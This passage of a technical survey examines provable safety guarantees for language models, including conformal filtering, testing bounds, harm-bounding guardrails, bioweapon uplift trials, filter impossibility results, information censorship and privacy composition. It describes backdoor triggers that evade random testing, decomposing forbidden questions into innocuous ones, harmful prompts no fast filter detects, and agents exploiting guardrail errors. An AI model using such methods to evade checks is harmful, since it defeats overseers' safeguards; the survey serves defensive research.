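An answer counts as correct even if every claim has been removed. An answer with many claims removed may also be useless, especially in mathematics, where later steps depend on earlier ones. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension called coherent factuality, which keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it depends on. This requires a correct map of the dependencies, which may not be available.

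Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, select whole answers instead of cutting claims from them. Their system draws 20 answers, discards those whose combined score is below a calibrated threshold, and picks one of the rest or abstains. The average error rate has the same limit as before. On mathematics problems, the answers it did give were complete more often as the target became stricter, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's method began to produce many incomplete ones. On biographies, a language model judge preferred the cut answers once abstentions counted against the new system. A different language model, GPT-5.4, labelled the claims in these experiments, so the guarantee applies to errors as GPT-5.4 labelled them.

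Some systems give a weaker guarantee so that they can keep more claims. *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks descriptions of images, limits the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. At a limit of 5%, every description with 20 claims could contain a false one.

### When the questions change

Exchangeability fails when users ask different questions from those in the labelled set. Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones. With a target of 80%, only 65% to 77% of answers were free of false claims, depending on the group. They then estimated how the two sets of questions differed and resampled the labelled answers to match, which raised the range to 75% to 84%. This correction requires a sample of the new questions.

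A change of model can have the same effect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied models that answer from reference documents. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on claims from a small open model, accuracy could fall below the target, and in mathematics it fell far below. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled set restored the target rate but left many more answers empty.

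### Tests without a failure

Testing alone also supports a guarantee on average, and the 3/n rule for a clean record follows from a short calculation. If a system fails on a fraction p of prompts, the probability that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Passing 3,000 tests without a failure supports a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, because a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is 0.23%. One failure among the 3,000 raises the 95% limit to about 0.16%. The developer has to draw the test prompts independently of the model's development. If the developer fixes the model after each failure and reruns the same prompts, an eventual clean record is weak evidence about other prompts.

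The event bound, applied to prompts instead of outputs, limits how much the failure rate can rise between testing and use. If no prompt is more than w times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing. For w = 10, the 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate in use.

When an attacker chooses the prompt, w has no useful limit. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a trigger of ten specific tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000. Ten tokens drawn at random match the trigger on average once in 10^50 tries, so no feasible number of random tests would find it. The limit of 0.1% is correct for random prompts, but someone who knows the trigger can make the model misbehave every time. A developer who cites such tests in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, therefore has to specify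 where the prompts came from.

### Why a calibrated model has to guess

Better training can reduce factual errors, but for some kinds of fact a theorem sets a minimum error rate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved such a limit for models trained to predict text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know".

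The proof uses the model to classify statements as valid or not. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. It is tested on a mix of half valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half errors, drawn uniformly at random from E. Let m be its misclassification rate on this mix, and let δ be the difference between the frequency of accepted statements in the model's output and their frequency in the training text. The model is well calibrated if δ is small.

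1. Every error that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E|. The fraction of errors accepted is therefore no larger than the probability that the model generates one of them.
2. The fraction of valid statements that the judge rejects differs by at most δ from the probability that the model generates something the judge would reject.
3. Anything the judge would reject is either an error or a valid statement with a probability of at most 1/|E|. All such valid statements together have a probability of at most |V|/|E|.
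4. The two fractions add up to 2m, so the model generates errors with probability at least 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

If nobody could tell the true statements from the false ones, m is large and the model must often be wrong. Birthdays are an example, because no pattern connects a name to a date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that, for facts of this kind, the error rate is at least

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

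with 99% probability. Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The share s matters because it estimates how often a question will be about a fact the model never saw, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of 100 million examples are birthdays that appear once, the limit is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or about 18% for a calibrated model. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90%, and the theorem gives no limit.

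The result depends on the facts being arbitrary. *Innovation* (2026) states the corresponding assumption in the earlier theorem, that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. The bound does not apply to a model that can work out an answer from other information.

Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated models. If δ were not close to zero, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down together would improve predictions of the training text, and training tends to find such improvements. But a deployed model does not have to stay calibrated in this sense. A program that answers from a database of checked facts and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes an error. It gives that reply far more often than the training text does, so δ is large and the lower limit disappears. Conformal filters avoid the limit in the same way when they delete claims.

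According to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, models seldom admit ignorance because their developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for saying "I don't know". The researchers propose stating a confidence level t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 90% likely to be right.

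### Checking a finished model on every input

A developer might try to verify that a finished model behaves well on all prompts, rather than testing a sample. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines known results to explain why no general procedure can do this. Ideally, a verifier would never approve a bad model, never reject a good one, and always finish in a reasonable time. Agarwal argues that it can have any two of these properties but not all three.

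Part of the argument is that, for any finite set of test inputs, a bad model could match a good one on all of them and misbehave elsewhere. A verifier that never approves a bad model must then reject both. This assumes that the verifier can only submit inputs. Agarwal's example is a program that outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a hidden cutoff, but anyone who can read the program can see the cutoff immediately.

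Reading the weights of a large network is less helpful, because deciding what they imply for all inputs is hard. Even for simple networks and simple properties, the problem is NP-complete, so under a standard conjecture no algorithm solves every case quickly. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of their behaviour. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited memory and precision, so only the NP-completeness result applies to them.

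In a small experiment, Agarwal trained a network with 129 parameters to give outputs of at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast method that never certifies a false property certified up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. The network classified only 95% of a grid of points correctly, so the property may be false in part of the square, and the experiment does not establish how much the method missed.

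The impossibility results are compatible with the guarantees for consensus sampling and differentially private training, because they concern procedures that must evaluate any model, whereas these methods build a system whose bound follows from how it works. Similarly, no program can determine for every other program whether it will stop, but a programmer can easily write a loop that stops after ten rounds. In Agarwal's terms, methods with a built-in bound give up completeness, because many harmless models have no proof of this kind.

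### Bounding harm under uncertainty

Guarantees by construction still need a reference. For an AI agent, a description of the world could serve instead. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* summarises a 2024 paper he wrote with Michael Cohen and others that pursues this idea. A guardrail weights many hypotheses about how the world works by how well they explain past data. Before each action, it searches for a hypothesis that predicts harm and still has substantial weight. If the predicted probability of harm is too high, the guardrail blocks the action.

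A standard argument shows how such a guardrail can have a guarantee:

1. Suppose the true hypothesis is on the list and starts with weight w₀. As data arrive, its weight changes, but the expected value of 1 divided by the weight never exceeds 1/w₀.
2. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight never falls below δ · w₀, however long the system runs. Here δ is a chosen risk of failure.
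3. The guardrail keeps every hypothesis with at least this weight and takes the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. Unless the event in step 2 fails, the true probability is no higher.

The cautious imitator in the previous section uses the same idea in reverse, taking the lowest probability that any plausible explanation gives to an action. The guardrail's drawback is excessive caution. If w₀ is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, the guardrail has to keep every hypothesis with a weight of at least 1 in 100,000. A single hypothesis that predicts a 30% chance of harm can then block an action that is safe under all the others.

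The open problems Bengio lists include avoiding overcaution, computing the weights for realistic hypotheses, finding the cautious hypothesis quickly enough, and translating a safety rule from ordinary language into an event that can be assigned a probability. A neural network would probably have to estimate the bound, and an agent might learn to exploit errors in the estimate. The experiments so far used toy problems small enough for exact calculation. The theorem also gives no protection if the true hypothesis was not among those considered.

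### Whether anyone can trust the world model

In 2024, David Dalrymple and others set out a broader programme of this kind, called Guaranteed Safe AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes its three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks each output against both before anyone acts on it. For an electricity grid, the AI might propose a switching plan, and the verifier would have to prove that no line will overload under any demand the world model allows.

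Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such proofs are only about the model of the world. Engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the lander would land safely, or even that its computer would not short-circuit. Dickson also argued that a realistic model would need complete data about the world's initial state, and he expected no such proofs for DNA synthesis machines, drones or chatbots.

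The reply is that every model is imperfect, but a useful one need not be exact. It can leave quantities open, for example by specifying only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, as long as the possibilities it allows include everything that can really happen. On this view, checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and ruling out any combination that could let the virus in, is enough to show that a virus cannot infect people, without simulating a human body. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

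This answers the demand for exactness, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that the model allows for everything. The virus test is sound only if every route to infection involves the interactions it covers, which is a claim about biology that no proof inside the model can establish. The reply also proposes a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler, trusted controller when they diverge. The verifier then only has to prove that the trusted controller could still recover after the next few steps. This works better for a power grid than for harms that are irreversible by the time anyone observes them.

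The proposal can tightly limit hidden messages. If the verifier also proves that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can only choose whether to give it or decline. That choice carries at most one bit, which is less than consensus sampling usually allows.

The reply largely concedes Dickson's point about chatbots. It calls Guaranteed Safe AI a poor fit for them because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. It recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as grids and supply chains. A world model for a chatbot would have to predict what readers do with the chatbot's answers.

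## Why dangerous capability uplift resists a bound

How people use a chatbot's answers matters most when those answers might help someone make a weapon. Researchers call such help capability uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines in the usual way, as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. Unlike whether an output copies a poem, which depends only on the output and the poem, uplift also depends on the person. An explanation of how to keep cells alive in a dish adds nothing to what a biologist can do but may add a lot for a beginner. Uplift is also relative to what the same person would have managed without the model, which nobody can observe directly.

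### What the trials found

Researchers estimate uplift with trials that randomly assign who may use a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half the people had only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off.

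Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, although chance could explain the difference. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

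The small effect was surprising because models had done so well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's organisers (METR, 2026). The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists two earlier trials without a significant effect, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by the research institute RAND, in which teams planned attacks.

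Trials run entirely on a computer can give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The models often did better alone than beginners did using them, so the participants were not getting the best available answers from the models.

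*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for a research exercise at Amazon. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with. Uplift counted as material if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions. Only plans for radiological weapons, not biological ones, showed material uplift. After Amazon added safeguards, the retested model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions.

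Developers use such evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs, but they measure uplift against different baselines. Amazon used public tools such as web search as its baseline. Reflection AI, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), judged the biological uplift from its open-weight model relative to Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Some decisions rest on a lack of evidence. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" significant help to people with a basic scientific education. Ruling out such help would require an upper limit on uplift.

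### What a theorem about uplift would need

The event bound can be extended from outputs to people. Suppose someone using a reference model would complete a project with probability s. If the max divergence between the deployed model and the reference is at most K bits over all the answers the person receives, then the same person using the deployed model succeeds with probability at most

2^K · s.

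Everything the person does with the answers, including laboratory work, is post-processing. Cohen's theorem about blameless users relies on the same step.

Limiting uplift compared with having no model requires a small K and a reference that is about as unhelpful as no model. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of people completed the core tasks without a model. From that rate, the limit on the success rate reaches 100% when K is 3.9 bits. Guaranteeing that the model at most doubles the success rate would require K to be one bit or less for the whole project. Participants sent about 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 in all, which would leave about 0.001 bits per answer. A budget of 20 bits, which can be harmless for copying, would be far too large here.

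More destructive projects presumably have much lower success rates, which would allow a larger K. The next problem is to find a suitable reference.

### Knowledge spread over many documents

A model usually learns a particular poem from copies of that poem, but it learns how to grow a virus from many textbooks, research papers, laboratory manuals and forum posts. Leaving out any one of these documents makes almost no difference, so the uplift from a single document, which differential privacy limits, is already close to zero.

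The guarantee weakens when it has to cover a whole literature instead of one document, because ε grows in proportion to the number of documents, a property called group privacy. A collection of papers widely used to study how to remove dangerous biological knowledge from models contains 24,453 documents. To keep their combined effect on any probability below a factor of ten, a developer would need an ε below 0.0001 per document. VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of 2 per sequence.

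This argument defeats guarantees for single documents, but a developer can treat all the documents on a subject as one unit and train without them. Someone still has to decide where the subject ends, which is hard because the techniques for growing a dangerous virus overlap with those for making a vaccine.

### Capable models know the same things

Consensus sampling works without anyone sorting documents, but it requires that some of the models rarely produce the harmful output. Capable models do not meet this requirement for dangerous knowledge, because two models that have learned virology well can both explain it. Consensus sampling then allows the explanation because the models agree.

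A reference model with little information about virology avoids this problem but creates another. If it gives each of ten specialised facts a probability of one in a thousand, an answer that states all ten correctly requires about 100 bits of divergence, whether the facts are used to make a vaccine or a weapon. A limit below 100 bits blocks both answers, and a higher limit allows both. Near access-freeness can separate copying from stating facts because copying requires far more bits, but it can't separate dangerous facts from useful ones in this way because dangerous facts require no more bits.

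A developer can still use a capable model as the reference to measure how much a new release adds to what is already available, as in Reflection AI's comparison with Kimi K3. This is a reasonable basis for deciding on a release, since withholding the new model would not remove the old one. But small increases compound when each release becomes the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the previous model, the chance ends up at 6.2 times its original level, although no single release looked important.

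### Permissible answers that add up

Even with a good reference, the unwanted set U may be the wrong thing to limit. Suppose someone wants to defraud pensioners and the model refuses to help. It may still explain how banks word their letters, which services older customers use and how to write in a reassuring tone. Office workers ask for the same information, so no sensible U contains any of these answers.

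*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak. An inferential adversary wants to learn something forbidden from any outputs that reveal it. In the paper's experiments, a program that split forbidden questions into innocuous ones generally extracted more information than a standard jailbreaking method.

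Defining U as a set of whole conversations would help, and the proof of the event bound would still work. But the attacker can open several accounts, use several companies' models and fill the gaps from a textbook, so that no single conversation contains the forbidden answer. A bound that covers this attacker has to apply to what the attacker ends up knowing.

### Requests that a filter cannot recognise

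Developers often put a filter in front of a model to block harmful requests. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves that some models cannot be made safe this way. Its main theorem shows that for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that runs about as fast as the innocent one. These harmful prompts make the model produce harmful outputs, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent prompts.

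The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that a sender can make quickly but that nobody can solve without a certain amount of computing time. Other versions rest on different assumptions:

| What the filter reads | Which filters fail | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts, if the attacker and the model share a secret key | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions |
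| Prompts, if the model has a public key | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption |
| Outputs | All efficient ones, including some slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A polynomial-time program is one whose running time does not grow too steeply with the length of its input, and any practical filter is such a program. The result for outputs uses a standard of harm constructed to suit the proof, so it shows that such a standard exists but not that people's actual idea of harm resembles it.

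All four results show that some model defeats the filters. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. Their example is a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum network that once seemed theoretical and later enabled a theft of more than $60 million.

The main theorem also does not cover a filter that has as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still use the untrusted model. That is a good question for someone who bought the model from a stranger, but less so for a company that filters its own model, has the weights and can afford to run a second copy. The theorem also does not cover a service that accepts only prompts from a short fixed list, because its filter can check the list.

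Under these assumptions, no fast external filter can be guaranteed to work for every model. Consensus sampling avoids this obstacle because it does not need to detect harm.

### Harmful outputs that become rare but never disappear

Developers usually train a model further on people's preferences after its initial training, to make harmful answers less likely. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call this further training support-preserving if every output that was possible before remains possible afterwards. They prove that support-preserving training cannot reduce the total probability of harmful outputs on a prompt to zero if it was positive before. The training multiplies each output's probability by a positive number, so the total stays positive.

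The theorem does not give how much probability a harmful answer keeps after training. If preference training divided a harmful answer's probability by 10^18, an answer that once appeared in one reply in a thousand would appear in one in 10^21, and the theorem would still hold. An output guarantee requires the probability to be small, but it need not be zero. Language models, including the reference models behind the guarantees for copying, normally give every text some positive probability.

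Dutt and colleagues also argue that a filter with a limited number of queries must leave some harm. This is true if the filter has to return one of the answers it samples, because all of them may be harmful, but not if it may refuse. Even without refusal, the remaining harm can be tiny. If each answer is independently harmful with probability 30%, a perfect judge choosing among 64 answers would be forced to return a harmful one with probability 3 × 10^-34.

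In the experiments, harm fell with more samples and then levelled off. The share of answers labelled harmful for Llama 3.2 3B was 42% with one query, 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, it was 24%, 12% and 9%. The filter chose the answer with the fewest suspicious keywords, and the harm labels also came from keywords. The plateau probably reflects a weak filter and prompts on which the model nearly always complied. It is evidence only about that filter and doesn't show what reshaping probabilities can achieve.

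### Limiting what an attacker learns

Glukhov and colleagues answer the problem of harmless answers that add up by limiting information instead of outputs. Take a forbidden question with a set A of forbidden answers. Let b(a) be the attacker's belief in answer a beforehand, and b(a | h) the belief after reading the system's replies h. The impermissible leakage is the sum, over all a in A, of

b(a | h) · log₂(b(a | h) / b(a)).

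If an attacker's belief in the one forbidden answer rises from 25% to 90%, the leakage is 1.66 bits, and if it rises to 100%, the leakage is 2 bits. The sum covers only forbidden answers, so becoming surer of a harmless answer does not count as leakage.

The expected leakage is the average of this sum over the replies the system might give. A system satisfies ε-information censorship if the expected leakage from one reply is at most ε for every prompt and every prior belief on a chosen list. The definition doesn't require a reference model or a set of forbidden outputs.

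A simple mechanism called randomised response achieves it:

1. The developer finds the largest expected leakage L that any prompt could cause for any attacker on the list.
2. For each prompt, the system gives the model's answer with probability ε/L, or always if L is no larger than ε.
3. Otherwise it returns a fixed safe reply, such as an empty one.

The safe reply leaks nothing, because chance alone decides when the system gives it. The expected leakage is therefore at most (ε/L) · L = ε. If an answer may leak 2 bits and the limit is 0.1 bits, the system answers 5% of prompts. Honest users get 5% of the usefulness they would have had without the mechanism. The cost rises with the attacker's ignorance, since a full answer then teaches them more:

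| Attacker's initial belief in the forbidden answer | Leakage from a full answer | Prompts answered at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 2 bits | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 1% |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 bits | 0.25% |

This sacrifices a lot for a weak guarantee. An average leakage of 0.1 bits here means a 5% chance of leaking the full 2 bits, so a limit on the average has the same weakness as a limit on KL divergence. If a single complete answer can do the damage, limiting its probability to one in a billion would require the system to answer only one prompt in a billion. Leakage also adds up over repeated questions. At a 5% chance per question, someone who asks 20 times gets one answer on average.

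A cleverer mechanism could do better than a coin toss, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for all of them. Let G be the information, in bits, that an honest user gains about their own question from one reply. Then, for every forbidden question,

G ≤ ε + R + P.

R is how uncertain someone who knew the forbidden answer would still be about the answer to the user's question. P is the information about permissible answers that an attacker gets from the reply. Suppose a doctor wants to know which of 16 equally likely strains is the most infectious, so the answer contains 4 bits of information. If the forbidden answer would reveal the strain and the reply contains nothing else, R and P are both zero, and the doctor can learn at most 0.1 of the 4 bits. If the doctor's question is unrelated to anything forbidden, R is 4 bits and the inequality doesn't limit what the doctor can learn. Users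 therefore lose information on dual-use questions, whose answers serve both good and bad purposes.

In practice, nobody knows how to compute L for a real language model, because it is a maximum over all prompts and all the attacker's possible beliefs. Information leakage also differs from uplift. Participants in the laboratory trial could ask the models anything, and about 95% still did not finish the core tasks, so leakage can greatly exceed practical help. Leakage can also be smaller than the help a user gets. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have outperformed the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks. A user who lets an agent do the work may learn almost nothing and still end up with the product.

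### Training without the dangerous documents

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of limiting what the model reveals. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it approved. This version's filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

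The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test about threat-related biology, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, whereas earlier safeguards often failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, but they expect good training material to be hard to obtain. They cite a similar finding for models of up to 500 million parameters.

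The protection fails when the prompt supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when each came with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

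This failure may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it. But a model still provides uplift if it explains the paper to a beginner who found it but couldn't understand it. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can use this weakness to its advantage by giving the dangerous documents only to trusted users.

Filtering helped with only some kinds of harm. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, such as scientific facts, and not for general tendencies such as insulting people.

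These results are measurements on multiple-choice questions. No theorem limits what the filtered models can work out from the biology they retain, and the filter may have missed relevant documents. In the bound for people, a filtered model is its own reference, so K is zero, but s is unknown, so a developer would still have to find out how much the model helps.

### Models with a narrow subject

A developer can also restrict a model to a few subjects. Emde and colleagues' certificates limit the probability that a model outputs a given off-topic text, whatever the prompt. For a tax assistant, that text could be a particular virology protocol. Splitting the request into parts gains the attacker little if every useful part is also off-topic. The attacker can still get ordinary help with money, planning and writing, which any criminal project may need.

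For a biology assistant, the dangerous answers are on-topic, so the certificate may not usefully limit them. Restricting the assistant to a narrower subject, such as plant diseases, might exclude most knowledge about human viruses while keeping the assistant useful to farmers. The method works best for systems whose purpose doesn't require dangerous knowledge.

### Impossible, costly or undefined

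A system cannot give information to a doctor and withhold it from an attacker who sends the same words, unless it has other evidence of who is asking. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast external filter can protect every model.

A laboratory can also leave a subject out of training, restrict a model to a narrow field or have it answer very few questions, but these measures make the model less useful. How much less depends on how closely the dangerous knowledge is tied to what honest users need. Leaving out virology barely affects a tax assistant, but it may make a model useless to a vaccine researcher.

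The largest gap is in the definition of uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes uplift as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise, whereas the guidelines for trials describe it as a change in people. A proof would need to specify who the person is, how long they may work, what they could use otherwise and how large an increase is acceptable, and neither definition settles these. If all four were specified, a developer might prove that a beginner is at most twice as likely to finish a given project with the new model as with a filtered one. Someone would then have to run a trial to find out how often beginners finish it with the filtered model.

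## From one response to a whole deployment: composition and budgets

People send a deployed model millions of prompts, and some send many prompts for a single purpose. We therefore have to extend a bound on one response to cover all the responses together. How fast the risk grows depends on whether one bad response is enough to cause harm or whether someone has to combine many responses to cause it.

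### Adding probabilities or multiplying ratios

If a single bad response can cause the harm, for example by revealing a private telephone number, the chance of at least one failure in a deployment is at most the sum of the limits for each response. With a limit of 10^-6 per response, a million responses contain at most one failure on average. If failures occur independently and at exactly that rate, the chance of at least one is 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the limit has to be 10^-8 per response. This bound holds even if users choose each prompt after reading the earlier responses, as long as the limit holds for every prompt.

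The calculation changes when the harm lies in many responses together. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, for example, describes a user who reconstructs the training data a few bits at a time. Suppose the max divergence from the reference is at most k bits for each response:

1. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its prompts and responses, each given everything before it.
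2. The user picks prompts in the same way whichever model answers, so the prompts cancel out of the ratio between the two models.
3. Each of N responses contributes a factor of at most 2^k, so the ratio for the conversation is at most 2^(Nk).

At 0.5 bits per response, 100 responses add up to 50 bits, a factor of about 10^15. The event bound still holds for any set of conversations, but with this much larger factor.

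Using the wrong rule can make a good guarantee look useless. Suppose the reference gives a telephone number with probability 10^-12 per response and the deployed model stays within 0.5 bits of it. Adding the per-response limits caps the probability that the number appears in any of 100 responses at 1.4 × 10^-10. Applying the factor of 10^15 instead gives a value above 1, which is no limit on a probability. Adding is the right rule if the whole number has to appear in one response, but it doesn't cover a user who collects the number one digit at a time.

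The two kinds of harm can also combine. If earlier responses have revealed nine of the ten digits and the user types them into the next prompt, even the reference model will complete the number about one time in ten, so the limit per response is much weaker than it was at the start.

Some conversations become harmful even when there is no secret to recover. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes sessions that become unsafe as a whole although every exchange stays below a risk threshold. It proposes monitors that track the whole session, for example how far the topic has drifted and how much sensitive information has accumulated. These monitors can catch what a filter on single responses misses, but they estimate risk instead of limiting it. They also depend on one session's history, so a user can reset them by opening a new session.

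### How differential privacy composes

Differential privacy has the most developed theory of composition. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, set out the two standard rules. Suppose a system gives n answers from the same private data, and each answer is (ε, δ)-DP. The basic rule adds up the parameters, for a total of nε and nδ. The advanced rule gives a total ε of

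nε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2n ln(1/δ′)),

and a total δ of nδ + δ′, where δ′ is an extra failure probability that the developer chooses.

The advanced rule is usually better because privacy losses partly cancel. The loss from one answer is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities with and without the unit of data. This loss can reach ε, but it can also be negative, and its average is at most about ε². Over many answers, the total therefore varies around its average by an amount that grows with √n, not n. The extra δ′ covers the rare cases in which the losses don't cancel.

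The table applies both rules to answers with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, using δ′ = 10^-6 for the advanced rule.

| Answers | Total ε, basic rule | Total ε, advanced rule | Factor allowed by the advanced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 | about 520 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 153 | 3 × 10^66 |

For 10,000 answers, the advanced rule turns a meaningless guarantee into a weak but usable one. At a million answers it no longer helps much, because the first term of the formula grows in proportion to n and is now larger than the second. To keep the total at 2 over a million answers, the system would have to limit ε to about 0.00035 per answer.

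The choice of δ′ matters for rare secrets. After 10,000 answers, the limit on the probability of guessing a nine-digit number is 520 × 10^-9 plus a δ′ of 10^-6, or about 1.5 in a million, mostly from δ′. Choosing a smaller δ′ increases the total ε, so the limit never falls much below one in a million.

### Filters and odometers

Both rules allow adaptive composition, in which the user chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. But the developer has to fix the number of answers and the ε of each one beforehand. In a real service, the developer doesn't know how many questions will arrive and may want to use a larger ε for harder ones. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps sending questions until an answer exceeds some threshold. It could run for any length of time, so no fixed ε describes it in advance.

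Rogers and colleagues define two tools for tracking privacy loss when the ε values may be chosen in response to earlier answers. A privacy filter stops the system before the total loss exceeds a preset budget. A privacy odometer needs no budget and reports an upper limit on the loss so far after each answer. Under the basic rule, adding up the ε values actually used gives a valid filter and odometer. Putting those values into the advanced formula does not, because the formula assumes they were chosen without regard to earlier answers. An odometer must also be correct at every moment, including when random losses peak, and Rogers and colleagues prove that it must sometimes report a slightly higher loss than a filter would allow for.

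The first filters had large constants that made them impractical. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed nearly all of this cost. Their filter lets the system give another answer as long as

√(2S ln(1/δ)) + S/2 ≤ ε,

where S is the sum of the squared ε values of all answers, including the next one. With δ = 10^-6 and a budget of 5.8, S can reach 1. The system can use this for 10,000 answers at 0.01, 2,500 at 0.02 or a million at 0.001, or for any mixture that it settles on along the way.

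A budget also lasts longer if the system deducts what each answer actually used rather than the worst case. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies a method whose budget use depends on how soon its search for a good response stops. The expected number of prompts it answers before the budget runs out is at least the total budget divided by the expected use per prompt. With a budget of 8 and an average use of 0.05 per prompt, the expected number is at least 160, compared with 16 if the system deducted the worst-case 0.5 each time.

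### Paying once, at training

A model trained with DP needs no filter on its answers to preserve the privacy guarantee. The developer uses up ε during training, and everything afterwards is post-processing, so even a million prompts add nothing to the privacy loss, whoever sends them and however they combine the answers.

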